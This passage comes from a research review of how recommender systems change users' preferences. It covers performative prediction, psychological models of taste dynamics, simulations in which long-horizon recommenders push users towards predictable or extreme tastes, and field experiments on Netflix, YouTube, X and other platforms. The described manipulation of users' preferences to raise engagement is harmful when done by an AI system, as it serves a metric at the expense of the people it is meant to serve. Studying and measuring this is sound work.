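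That inference is also uncertain for people. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, at least two of them chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. Real events also often leave preferences much as they were, so an assistant that assumed every new job or move brought new tastes would often be wrong. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks, who rated six relevant preferences before and after experiences they had planned. In 17.5% of 470 cases, two to five of the ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be noise, since people often answer the same question differently on two occasions and the calculation does not correct for this.

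*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of real behaviour on Meta's social media platforms. To protect privacy, the creators of the underlying dataset combined records from groups of about ten people with similar interests, then resampled the pooled records to produce artificial users. Jiang and colleagues took 200 of these users, with more than a million actions over 30 days, and used a language model to add details such as chatbot conversations and calendars.

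One test measured whether a system would stop using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it expired. Scores ranged from about 57% to 80%. The weakest system retrieved individual stored facts about the user, which can match the topic of a question but be out of date. It relied on the expired interest in 51% of cases.

Another test asked systems to rank 16 posts, including one that the user would soon engage with. A system earned full marks for placing that post first, less for second to fifth place, and nothing below that. Scores ranged from about 25% to 35%. A random order would average about 18% under the standard version of this scoring rule, assuming only the target post earns credit. The user's history helped the systems predict, but a long record of what someone liked was only a modest guide to what that person would do next.

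### Does repeated engagement show a stable interest?

Jiang and colleagues also traced 1,554 sustained interests through the engagement records. They classified 77% as reinforced, meaning that the user kept returning to the same category, and suggest that these interests can support stable personalisation. They classified 8% as emerging and 13% as diminishing, and the rest were brief bursts.

These figures probably overstate how stable individual interests are. The researchers looked only at sustained interests, and 30 days is too short to reveal many lasting changes. Because each artificial user's record came from several people, an interest can appear to continue when one person engages with a topic early in the month and another does later.

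A deeper problem is that people can engage only with what they see. Suppose Ines likes one in five of the cycling posts in her feed. In the first week the feed shows her 10, and she likes 2. The recommender responds by showing her 50 a week, and she likes 10. It later switches to gardening and shows her only 5 cycling posts, and she likes 1. Someone counting her likes might conclude that her interest in cycling grew and then faded, but she liked one in five of the posts throughout.

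The PersonaMem-v3 records include posts that users skipped, so researchers could calculate the share of posts in a category that drew a positive response. This would correct the cycling example, but a rise in the share would not always mean that the user's preferences had changed, because the feed also selects which cycling posts to show and might pick better ones in some weeks. If preferences did change, the feed might have caused the shift by showing so many cycling posts.

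Jiang and colleagues recognise part of the problem. When their software looks for deeper motives behind a preference, it can instead attribute the behaviour to "algorithmic exposure" or habitual scrolling. But a language model makes this judgement from the record, which doesn't show what the user would have done with a different feed. The feed may well have partly produced some of the reinforced interests, but to find out how many, a platform would have to randomly vary how much of a topic users see.

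### What accuracy leaves open

An accurate forecast of a later rating may still have influenced that rating. The site could have correctly predicted that Ines would come to give war films four stars even if its own recommendations that winter had changed her taste.

If the site asks Ines for her own forecast instead, her answer may partly reflect what the site has shown her. The earlier MovieLens experiment found that recommendations can change what members expect of films they have not seen. Chen and colleagues also point out that asking about a film may draw a member's attention to it.

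Accuracy also does not show that the person is better off. If a recommender perfectly predicts Ines's ratings of ten films she had already decided to watch, it has not improved her evenings, because she would have watched those films anyway. A second recommender is wrong by a full star on average, but it leads her to a film she had never heard of and rates 5, on an evening when she would otherwise have watched one she would rate 3. The less accurate recommender has helped her more, because the benefit depends on what she would have chosen without it.

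Even Ines's rating may leave out something she cares about. She might honestly give five stars to a series that keeps her awake until two in the morning and still wish the site had not suggested it on a weeknight. Kleinberg (2023) calls this kind of difficulty an "inversion problem", in which the real goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure directly and that has to be inferred from behaviour. A model can get better at predicting behaviour without solving that problem.

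The MovieLens comparison was not designed to measure whether members benefited. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which a site would randomly decide whether to ask members for forecasts and whether to use their answers. If the site also asked members some weeks later how satisfied they were with what they had watched, it could learn whether better forecasts had led to better choices.

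## Models of recommenders that change the preferences they learn from

A perfectly accurate recommender may still have moved a person's taste towards its predictions. A small calculation illustrates how hard this can be to detect from a site's records. Its numbers are invented, except the pull of 0.35, which comes from the joke experiment.

Suppose again that Ines would give a typical musical 3 stars but reports 3.35 because the site predicts 4. Each week the site shows her another musical of the same quality and predicts that she will give it the same rating as the last one. In one version, her taste never changes. In the other, her taste also moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction every week.

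| Week | Prediction (taste fixed at 3) | Measured error | Taste (moving) | Prediction (moving taste) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.65 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 0.23 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 0.08 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0.03 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| Eventually | 3.00 | 0 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0 |

The measured error shrinks to zero in both versions, so you can't tell from accuracy whether the site has changed her. The error shrinks faster when her taste changes, so a manager who compared the two columns of errors would prefer the software that had changed her.

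If k is the pull on her ratings and m is the share of the gap her taste closes each week, her taste ends up m/(1 − k + m) of the way to the first prediction. Here that is 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. With no pull on her ratings it would be 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, because the site would correct its prediction sooner. Preference pollution, which changes only what people report, can therefore enlarge a real shift in their preferences.

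A randomised test could distinguish the two versions. The site could give some people with Ines's taste a first prediction of 4 and others a first prediction of 2. If taste is fixed, both groups' ratings end at 3, but if it moves, they end at 3.13 and 2.87, even though each group's predictions match its ratings perfectly.

### Predictions that create their own evidence

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another of their examples is recommendations that shape preferences. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a two-step cycle in which designers optimise a model and using the model then shifts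 the data.

When a model with settings θ is in use, people produce data D(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no model put in its place would have a lower average error on the data people would then produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data produced under a stable model cannot show that the model is not optimal. The records don't include how people would have behaved under a different model.

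Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to films. Suppose Ines would like 70% of thrillers and 30% of musicals without the site's influence. The site promotes thrillers more strongly when it predicts she will like more of them, and each 10 points by which its forecast exceeds 50% adds 2 points to the share she likes. For musicals, each 10 points by which the forecast falls below 50% subtracts 2 points.

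| Forecast for thrillers | Share she then likes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the site keeps retraining, its forecast rises from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at a stable 75%. A forecast of 83% has a lower error, even though it is nearly 7 points too high, because it makes her like more thrillers, and outcomes further from even odds are easier to predict. A designer who knew how the site influenced her and cared only about error would therefore exaggerate the forecast to make her more predictable.

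Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to the model. They also prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that this limit can be too loose to guarantee anything. In one version of their counterexample, each retraining shrinks the model's single setting θ by a quarter, towards 0. The loss of each model on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining leads to the worst possible model. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed but cannot tell whether those ideas make sense outside it.

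An optimal model minimizes only the error that the platform chose to measure, which may have little to do with whether Ines is better off. The basic framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used. A lasting preference shift breaks this assumption, because Ines would rate a musical differently before and after her taste changed, even if the model predicted a 3 both times.

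### Three ways for a taste to move

To predict a shift in taste, designers need a model of how taste responds to what people see. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three effects from psychology into equations. The vector p represents a person's real taste, not the software's estimate u, and v represents the item shown. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast taste changes.

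Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often:

change in p = γ(v − p)

Operant conditioning, in this model, turns people towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse:

change in p = γ|s|(±v − p)

The surprise s is the latest rating minus a weighted average of earlier ratings, passed through a function that limits its size. (The paper reverses this subtraction, but its explanation treats better-than-expected content as a positive surprise.) The sign before v matches the sign of s.

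Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings to their usual level, so taste drifts back to a fixed baseline b whatever the site shows:

change in p = γ(b − p)

Suppose Ines has the taste vector (1.2, −0.5) and watches the war film, with vector (0.6, 0.8), when γ is 0.1. Before watching it, she would have rated such a film 0.32 stars above its average. Mere exposure raises this to 0.39. Under operant conditioning, a good surprise of 0.5 raises it to 0.35, while an equally large bad surprise lowers it to 0.25, a change about twice as large. Curmei and colleagues note this asymmetry and say that real users may not show it.

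The best recommender depends on which of the three equations describes how the user's taste changes. Under mere exposure, repetition works well. In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item, and the user's taste converged on it. Under operant conditioning, the same recommender produced a cycle of enthusiasm and boredom. At first each rating exceeded expectations, and taste moved further towards the item. Once expectations caught up, a small disappointment moved taste away from it, and ratings fell faster than expectations until the user had almost no preferences left. Recommenders that chose more randomly caused smaller swings. If hedonic adaptation is the only effect, the best policy is to match the user's baseline taste, and ordinary software that assumes fixed preferences would be right in the long run.

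Psychologists have evidence that exposure to something can increase or decrease how much people like it. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional exposure to a product's shape raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another study, happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and in a third, happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Most of these exposures were much shorter than a winter of film recommendations, so the studies don't show which effect would dominate on a film site.

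The equations also capture the findings imperfectly. The mere exposure equation raises a person's liking for an item only up to v·v, the item vector's dot product with itself. For the courtroom drama this is 1.00, but Ines already rates the drama 1.26 above average, so under this equation seeing more dramas like it would slightly lower her liking for it. The hedonic adaptation equation does not depend on what the site shows, so it cannot represent someone who tires of one song while still enjoying others. Curmei and colleagues present the models as examples of a method and did not fit them to data from a working recommender.

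A platform could test the models of mere exposure and hedonic adaptation by promoting a topic to randomly chosen users and then stopping. With mere exposure alone, the users' taste for the topic would stay where the promotion left it until something else changed it. With hedonic adaptation, their taste would drift back even if they saw nothing new.

One simulation by Curmei and colleagues also bears on the usual remedy for filter bubbles, which is to measure variety as well as engagement. A softmax recommender picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings. If tastes are fixed, it gives the best possible trade-off between average rating and variety. The researchers altered it to show only items lying in the direction that the user's estimated taste had just moved. The altered version did worse with fixed tastes. With mere exposure, it beat the ordinary softmax recommender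 on both ratings and variety because it kept leading the user's taste around in a circle, and a platform that tracked both measures would have counted this as an improvement.

### When almost any recommendation succeeds

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule called biased assimilation. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel:

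new p = p + η(p·v)v, rescaled to length 1

All vectors have length 1, so the rating p·v runs from −1 to 1, and η sets how strongly each item affects taste.

If the site repeatedly shows Ines the same kind of film and her first rating is above zero, her taste converges on that kind of film. With η at 0.1 and a first rating of 0.2, her rating reaches 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. The total shortfall from a perfect score never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the site continues, so her average rating approaches the maximum.

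The software therefore needs to find only one thing that she mildly likes. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics reward recommenders that learn very little about people's preferences and change them instead. If the site shows each user the available item nearest to their tastes, people who start with somewhat different tastes converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety "mode collapse".

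They then consider a different goal, keeping a person's taste where it started. No single item can do this unless it matches the taste exactly, because even the closest item pulls the taste towards itself. A random mix of items can do it if their pulls balance. In two dimensions, suppose two items lie 30 degrees from Ines's taste, one on each side. Showing each half the time keeps her taste near its starting point. If the items lie 60 degrees away instead, the same policy fails because any small movement towards one item makes her like it more and the other less, until she favours one and rejects the other.

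The guarantee requires that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time, that the catalogue contains suitable items and that the site knows the starting taste. The last condition is difficult to meet because the site collects each rating after an exposure that changes the taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that noiseless ratings can in principle reveal the starting taste, at least locally, if the items are varied enough, but they leave noisy ratings to later work. The model also omits boredom, which they acknowledge would have the opposite effect. With enough boredom, repeatedly recommending one mildly liked film would stop working.

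Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, reach a more extreme result for matrix factorisation. Their software converts the dot product into a probability that the person will like an item. They assume that the true probability is always higher than the prediction when the software predicts that the person will like the item, and lower when it predicts dislike. With one set of values from their equations, the software predicts a 67% probability that Ines will like a video, and the true probability is 83%. If the software raises its prediction to 83%, the true probability rises to about 86%.

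Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the software's expected updates stop only when its estimate of a user's taste is a zero vector, which predicts a 50% chance for every item, and that any other starting vector grows longer with each update. In their simulations, predictions for individual items moved towards 0% or 100%. Even when only 0.1% of the simulated items were of a problematic type, the probability of showing them to a user inclined to like them kept rising, with similar but acceptable items acting as a bridge. Software that updated its estimate of taste more slowly reduced the effect.

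This proof depends mostly on its assumption about the user. Curmei and colleagues object that, under this assumption, the software's estimate affects the person's preferences directly, which may get the causal relationship wrong. Ines cannot see her estimated taste vector, and a change in that vector should affect her only through what the site shows her. The proof is good evidence that a loop of this kind has no stable end point, but it is not evidence that real users are in such a loop.

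Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a test on Facebook. They found users for whom more than a quarter of recommended videos in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. The researchers multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and compared them with a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result suggests that the feed had been showing these people so many of the videos that it reduced their engagement. It does not show that their tastes had changed, because the experiment did not measure taste separately from behaviour.

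### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose that a platform should estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before using it. Their method starts by inferring hidden preferences from records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from the history so far, and an assumed choice rule converts this estimate into a probability for each item in the next list. Training adjusts the network so that the items people chose receive high probabilities.

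The platform can then simulate the new recommender. In each round, the recommender produces a list, the trained model samples a choice from it, and both go into the simulated history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how tastes would develop.

To judge whether the forecast is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with no change and with "natural" shifts, the changes that would occur if the person saw randomly selected content. They consider both relatively safe. They then ask how much the person would have valued the items she chose under the new recommender if she had kept her initial tastes, or if she had the tastes that a random feed would have produced. If Ines would have disliked her current choices in both cases, the recommender has probably changed her a great deal.

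The last step adds these two values to the training objective, which penalises the recommender for engagement that depends on altered tastes. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most started near 130 degrees. A myopic recommender considered only the immediate response, while a long-horizon one was trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps.

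| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but people with the users' original tastes would have got almost nothing from its choices. Penalising it for shifting preferences raised the sum of the three evaluation measures from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though few companies would agree. The rise in the sum is also less impressive because the penalised systems were trained on the same three measures. It shows that training can reduce these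 shifts, but not that the measures capture what is good for people.

These scores were calculated with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes changed. A real platform would have to rely on the trained model, which overestimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon system. Measured by users' initial tastes, the model's estimate was 1.28, when the correct figure was −0.08. Measured by their tastes after a random feed, the estimate was 2.05, when the correct figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised system well above the unpenalised one. The method therefore looks more useful for comparing two candidate recommenders than for certifying that either is safe.

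The assumed choice rule is another weak point. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates remained good when they made the rule moderately wrong but got worse as the error grew.

### Does planning ahead reward making people predictable?

According to a common argument, a recommender that maximises long-run engagement will learn to make its users more predictable. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because the catalogue has more content for them, and others because the people who hold them choose more consistently. A system that plans far enough ahead can increase total engagement by moving users towards these tastes, even if it loses a few clicks at first. Nobody has to intend this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most engagement.

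The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows that the argument can work, but they acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting has this property. They made users' choices more random in some parts of the circle than in others. Under their choice rule, a user offered two equally available items, one that matches her taste exactly and one unrelated to it, would pick the matching item 73% of the time if her taste were 80 degrees and 98% of the time if it were 270 degrees. The long-horizon system moved users towards the more predictable region.

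They also simulated users who choose their next tastes partly for convenience, favouring tastes that the content they expect to see would satisfy. This rule comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Curmei and colleagues criticise the paper for not discussing whether the theory applies to recommender users.

Predictability alone is also worth little to a platform, because a user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable and earns it nothing. The platform's incentive is to create tastes that lead to more engagement, and these may or may not be more extreme or more predictable.

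Whether the incentive matters in practice depends on its size. Suppose Ines clicks on 30% of the posts in her feed. To change her taste, the system must show her 20 posts that she clicks on only 25% of the time, after which her rate rises to 31%. The system loses one click on average while showing those 20 posts, then gains one for every 100 posts that follow. It gains clicks overall only if she sees more than 100 further posts and her taste does not drift back. The system must also detect the gain, and distinguishing a rate of 31% from one of 30% takes roughly 34,000 recommendations in each of two groups by the usual statistical standards. One person's history is far too short for that, but a large platform could quickly collect the data from many users. Noise alone would therefore not prevent a platform from learning to change users' tastes, though matching posts better to existing tastes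 may offer much larger gains.

A recommender can shift users' preferences without long-term planning. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic recommender pushed users towards the same region as the long-horizon one, only less strongly. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, found a similar effect with a much simpler recommender that counts clicks on headlines for and against a position. It mostly shows the side with the higher click rate so far, and sometimes shows the other side to keep learning.

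The user's opinion runs from −1 to 1. After each headline, it becomes a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the headline's position, which is either −1 or 1. Her chance of clicking is ½ + ½ × opinion × position. Suppose Ines starts with an opinion of 0.2 in favour of a new tram line, and that her initial opinion and each headline have equal weight. The equations then give these long-run averages:

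| Share of headlines in favour | Her opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.6 | 80% |

The recommender gains clicks by making her opinion more extreme, although it optimises only for clicks on the next headline. Rossi and colleagues conclude that more randomness reduces the effect on opinion but also reduces clicks. If a few early chance clicks led the software to make 90% of the headlines critical of the tram, her average opinion would settle at −0.3. She would then click on 65% of the critical headlines and 35% of the favourable ones, and from the records she would appear to have opposed the tram all along.

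Lankireddy and colleagues studied a contextual bandit, a type of software that learns by trying recommendations and observing the response. The bandit treated users' tastes as fixed even though its recommendations were changing them. They found that it still learned those tastes correctly under some conditions, but that versions relying more on what they had already learned could polarise users.

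These results weaken the case for one proposed safeguard, stopping recommenders from planning ahead. This would remove the incentive to give up clicks now to make users' tastes more pliable later, but it would not prevent the shifts that result from maximising immediate clicks. The results also mean that users becoming more extreme is not enough to establish long-term optimisation as the cause. To establish that, researchers would have to randomly assign users of the same platform to recommenders that plan ahead or to ones that maximise only immediate clicks, and compare the results.

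### Is a random feed a neutral baseline?

People's tastes change even without recommenders, so any measure of harmful influence needs some idea of how tastes would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a random feed for this purpose, but that choice is open to several objections.

A random feed influences people too. In their own simulation, it moved users from around 130 degrees towards 80 degrees, the opposite direction from the long-horizon recommender. In the tram example, a balanced random feed halves the strength of Ines's opinion, from 0.2 to 0.1. When Curmei and colleagues combined random recommendations with mere exposure, the simulated user's preferences stayed weak and fluctuated around zero. Judged against a random feed, a recommender that helped someone develop a lasting love of opera would seem to have interfered with her natural development.

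The baseline also depends on the catalogue. If 80% of the available articles favoured the tram, a random feed would move Ines's opinion to 0.4 instead of 0.1, and a campaign group could change the "natural" result by publishing more articles. A random feed doesn't resemble life without a recommender either, because Ines would then find films through friends, critics and searches, which are all selective.

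Carroll and colleagues anticipate much of this. Ideally, they would compare users with a person who could consider all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. No platform can observe such a person, so they use random lists as an approximation that at least removes the recommender's own choices. They treat a large departure from this baseline as a reason to investigate, without claiming that every departure is harmful, and accept that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also combine the random feed with users' initial tastes so that the result does not depend on a single standard.

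This is a reasonable defence of using the random feed as an alarm, but a weaker defence of using it as a training target, because the penalty discourages good and bad changes alike before anyone has investigated them. A platform could reduce the problem by replacing the random feed with something closer to what people would otherwise have seen, such as a list chosen by editors or a feed limited to accounts the user follows. But comparing a recommender with any such baseline still shows only how far it has moved someone. Whether she would welcome the change depends on her meta-preferences.

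## Field experiments on working recommenders and social media feeds

In experiments with real users, researchers can measure how much recommendations change people, which they have to assume in simulations. They have measured three kinds of outcome: choices (what people watch, click on or follow), stated satisfaction (what people say about an item or a feed), and attitudes (views about something beyond the feed, such as a policy). Researchers can call a change in attitude lasting only if they find it again after the exposure has ended. If a feed shows Ines more cycling videos, she may watch more of them without enjoying them, or enjoy them and forget about cycling once they stop appearing.

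### Films on MovieLens and Netflix

In their MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations can inform people about films they are unsure of. They also measured what people watched, following 1,006 users for up to six months and comparing viewing across each user's three random groups of 250 films. Recommended films appeared among the eight "top picks" on the site's homepage. MovieLens does not play films, so users reported what they had watched and when.

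| Group of films | Share watched |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.2% |
| Shown only in surveys | 1.4% |
| Eligible for recommendation | 3.2% |

These figures cover the films that users saw in a survey or recommendation and the similarly ranked films in the other groups. Across all 750 films, eligibility for recommendation added 0.8 percentage points, or about two films per user, compared with appearing only in surveys. The researchers randomised films rather than people, so the result does not show whether users watched more films in total or replaced one film with another.

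Reminders that a film exists seem to explain little of the increase, because the surveys also reminded users. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by giving people information, and they repeat this in a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*. A recommendation also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. But a place at the top of the homepage is a more prominent reminder than a survey question, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of information from the effect of a reminder.

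The measured changes in belief were small. On average, a recommendation did not detectably change how sure users were about a film or how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. For users who were as unsure as the scale allowed, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved their expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction. That shift would barely affect viewing, because users were only about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. The true shifts may have been larger. The researchers could ask again only about films that users had not yet watched, which excluded the cases where a recommendation worked best.

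Anchoring could also explain a shift towards the site's number. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledged this in their plan for the experiment (*The Value of Recommender Systems*, 2021) and said that a fall in uncertainty would support the information explanation. Uncertainty did fall among the least certain users, but only by about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that recommendations change choices than of why they do.

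In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on Netflix. They randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million people. For five weeks, Netflix recommended each group more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from others. The outcome was again choice, meaning whether someone watched a title for a minimum number of minutes.

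The researchers used this experiment to check a model they had built from ordinary viewing records. The model gives each title a score for each user, which is the dot product of a taste vector and a title vector, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. It also predicts substitution. If Netflix promotes some crime dramas less and they lose 100 views, the model predicts how many of those views go to each of the other titles and how many disappear because people watch nothing. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results, so it appears to predict short-term choices well.

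Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to estimate how often people would watch something on Netflix under simpler recommenders. Viewing would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, by 12% with a list of popular titles and by 16% with random recommendations. These are forecasts, because no group in the experiment received any of the three recommenders.

The model also helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of choosing who receives it. People who receive a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who does not. In the model, 51% of this gap exists because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch, and 42% because recommendations work better on those people. The remaining 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. Crediting the recommender with the whole gap would overstate its effect by a factor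 of about two.

The model lets a user's preferences change with everything she has watched. If she watches a sports film, the model may predict that she will watch more sport. But she might do so because the film gave her a taste for sport or because she already had one, and the researchers did not try to separate these explanations. They also chose not to estimate how much users benefit from recommendations.

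### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

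About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The campaign backfired. During the campaign, late-night use was 15% higher and total use 2% higher in the first group than in the second. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had disappeared.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. The reminders produced new data about what these people liked, and the software adjusted their feeds. Over the following eight weeks, the first group's feeds contained more games, anime and sport, and less news and music. Games, for example, rose from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommended videos.

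A preference shift could also have kept people watching. To assess this, Luo and colleagues looked separately at what the app recommended and how often people played it. Recommendations increased most in categories popular with people who already liked celebrity content. The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, without a clear link to celebrities. They argue that a new taste for celebrity content would have produced such a link. They also found no change in the viewing of live broadcasts, which a different system recommends, so it seems unlikely that people became more attached to the whole app.

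They accept that they cannot fully rule out changes in the users. The feed responds to what people do, so a change in taste would also have changed the recommendations. A better test would reset the software's estimates of taste to their pre-campaign values for a random half of the first group. If those users still stayed up later than the control group, the campaign probably changed the users as well as the software.

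The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If the reminders caused all of it, people who saw one because of the campaign increased their late-night use by 93% on average, which is a surprising response to a video that usually lasted less than thirty seconds. The app collected no survey answers, so nobody knows whether users were glad to find more videos they liked or sorry to lose sleep.

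### Recommended videos about politics

Some critics argue that YouTube's recommendations make people's politics more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site similar to YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations, and altered the recommendations there.

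In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned a week later. Each started with one video and then chose the next from a list of four. A random half got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue. The others got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the sequence of videos, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

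The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy opinions, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average and answered the final questions straight afterwards.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers. They are weaker evidence about the effects of watching slanted videos, because the two groups may have watched fairly similar ones. Someone who chose at random from the slanted list four times would watch about 2.5 videos on the same side as the first video, compared with 2 from the balanced list. Real viewers do not choose at random, but their freedom to choose still limits how different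 a recommender can make the two groups' viewing. The starting video, which the researchers also assigned at random, did affect moderates' attitudes.

### Feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. Many people took this as a sign that feed algorithms have little political influence.

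Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching an algorithm off is not the reverse of switching it on, because the algorithm may already have influenced the user. They tested both on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

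| Outcome at the end | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

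All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change. Neither switch affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than the other one.

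The researchers also collected posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People usually keep following an account, so its posts would still appear in a chronological feed after the algorithm was turned off. This could explain both the null result on X and the earlier one on Meta's platforms.

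Chance is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. Equal and opposite effects would have added up to zero on the overall index, but these added up to about 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the standard error. However, the two results come from different groups of people. Those who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but acknowledge that differences in personality could still matter.

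The experiment also did not directly show that the change in attitudes lasts, because participants answered the final survey while they were still supposed to be using their assigned feeds. Researchers could test persistence by switching the algorithm on for chronological users for seven weeks, then repeating the survey some months after switching it off. If the change in attitudes remained, it would be a preference shift.

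Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted change to people's feeds on X. They used a browser extension to raise or lower the ranking of posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this did influence affective polarisation. A feed can therefore affect how people feel about the other party, but replacing the whole algorithm changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may be weak or cancel out.

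### What people engage with and what they say they want

None of these experiments shows whether people get the feed they would ask for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of 806 Twitter (now X) users over about two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

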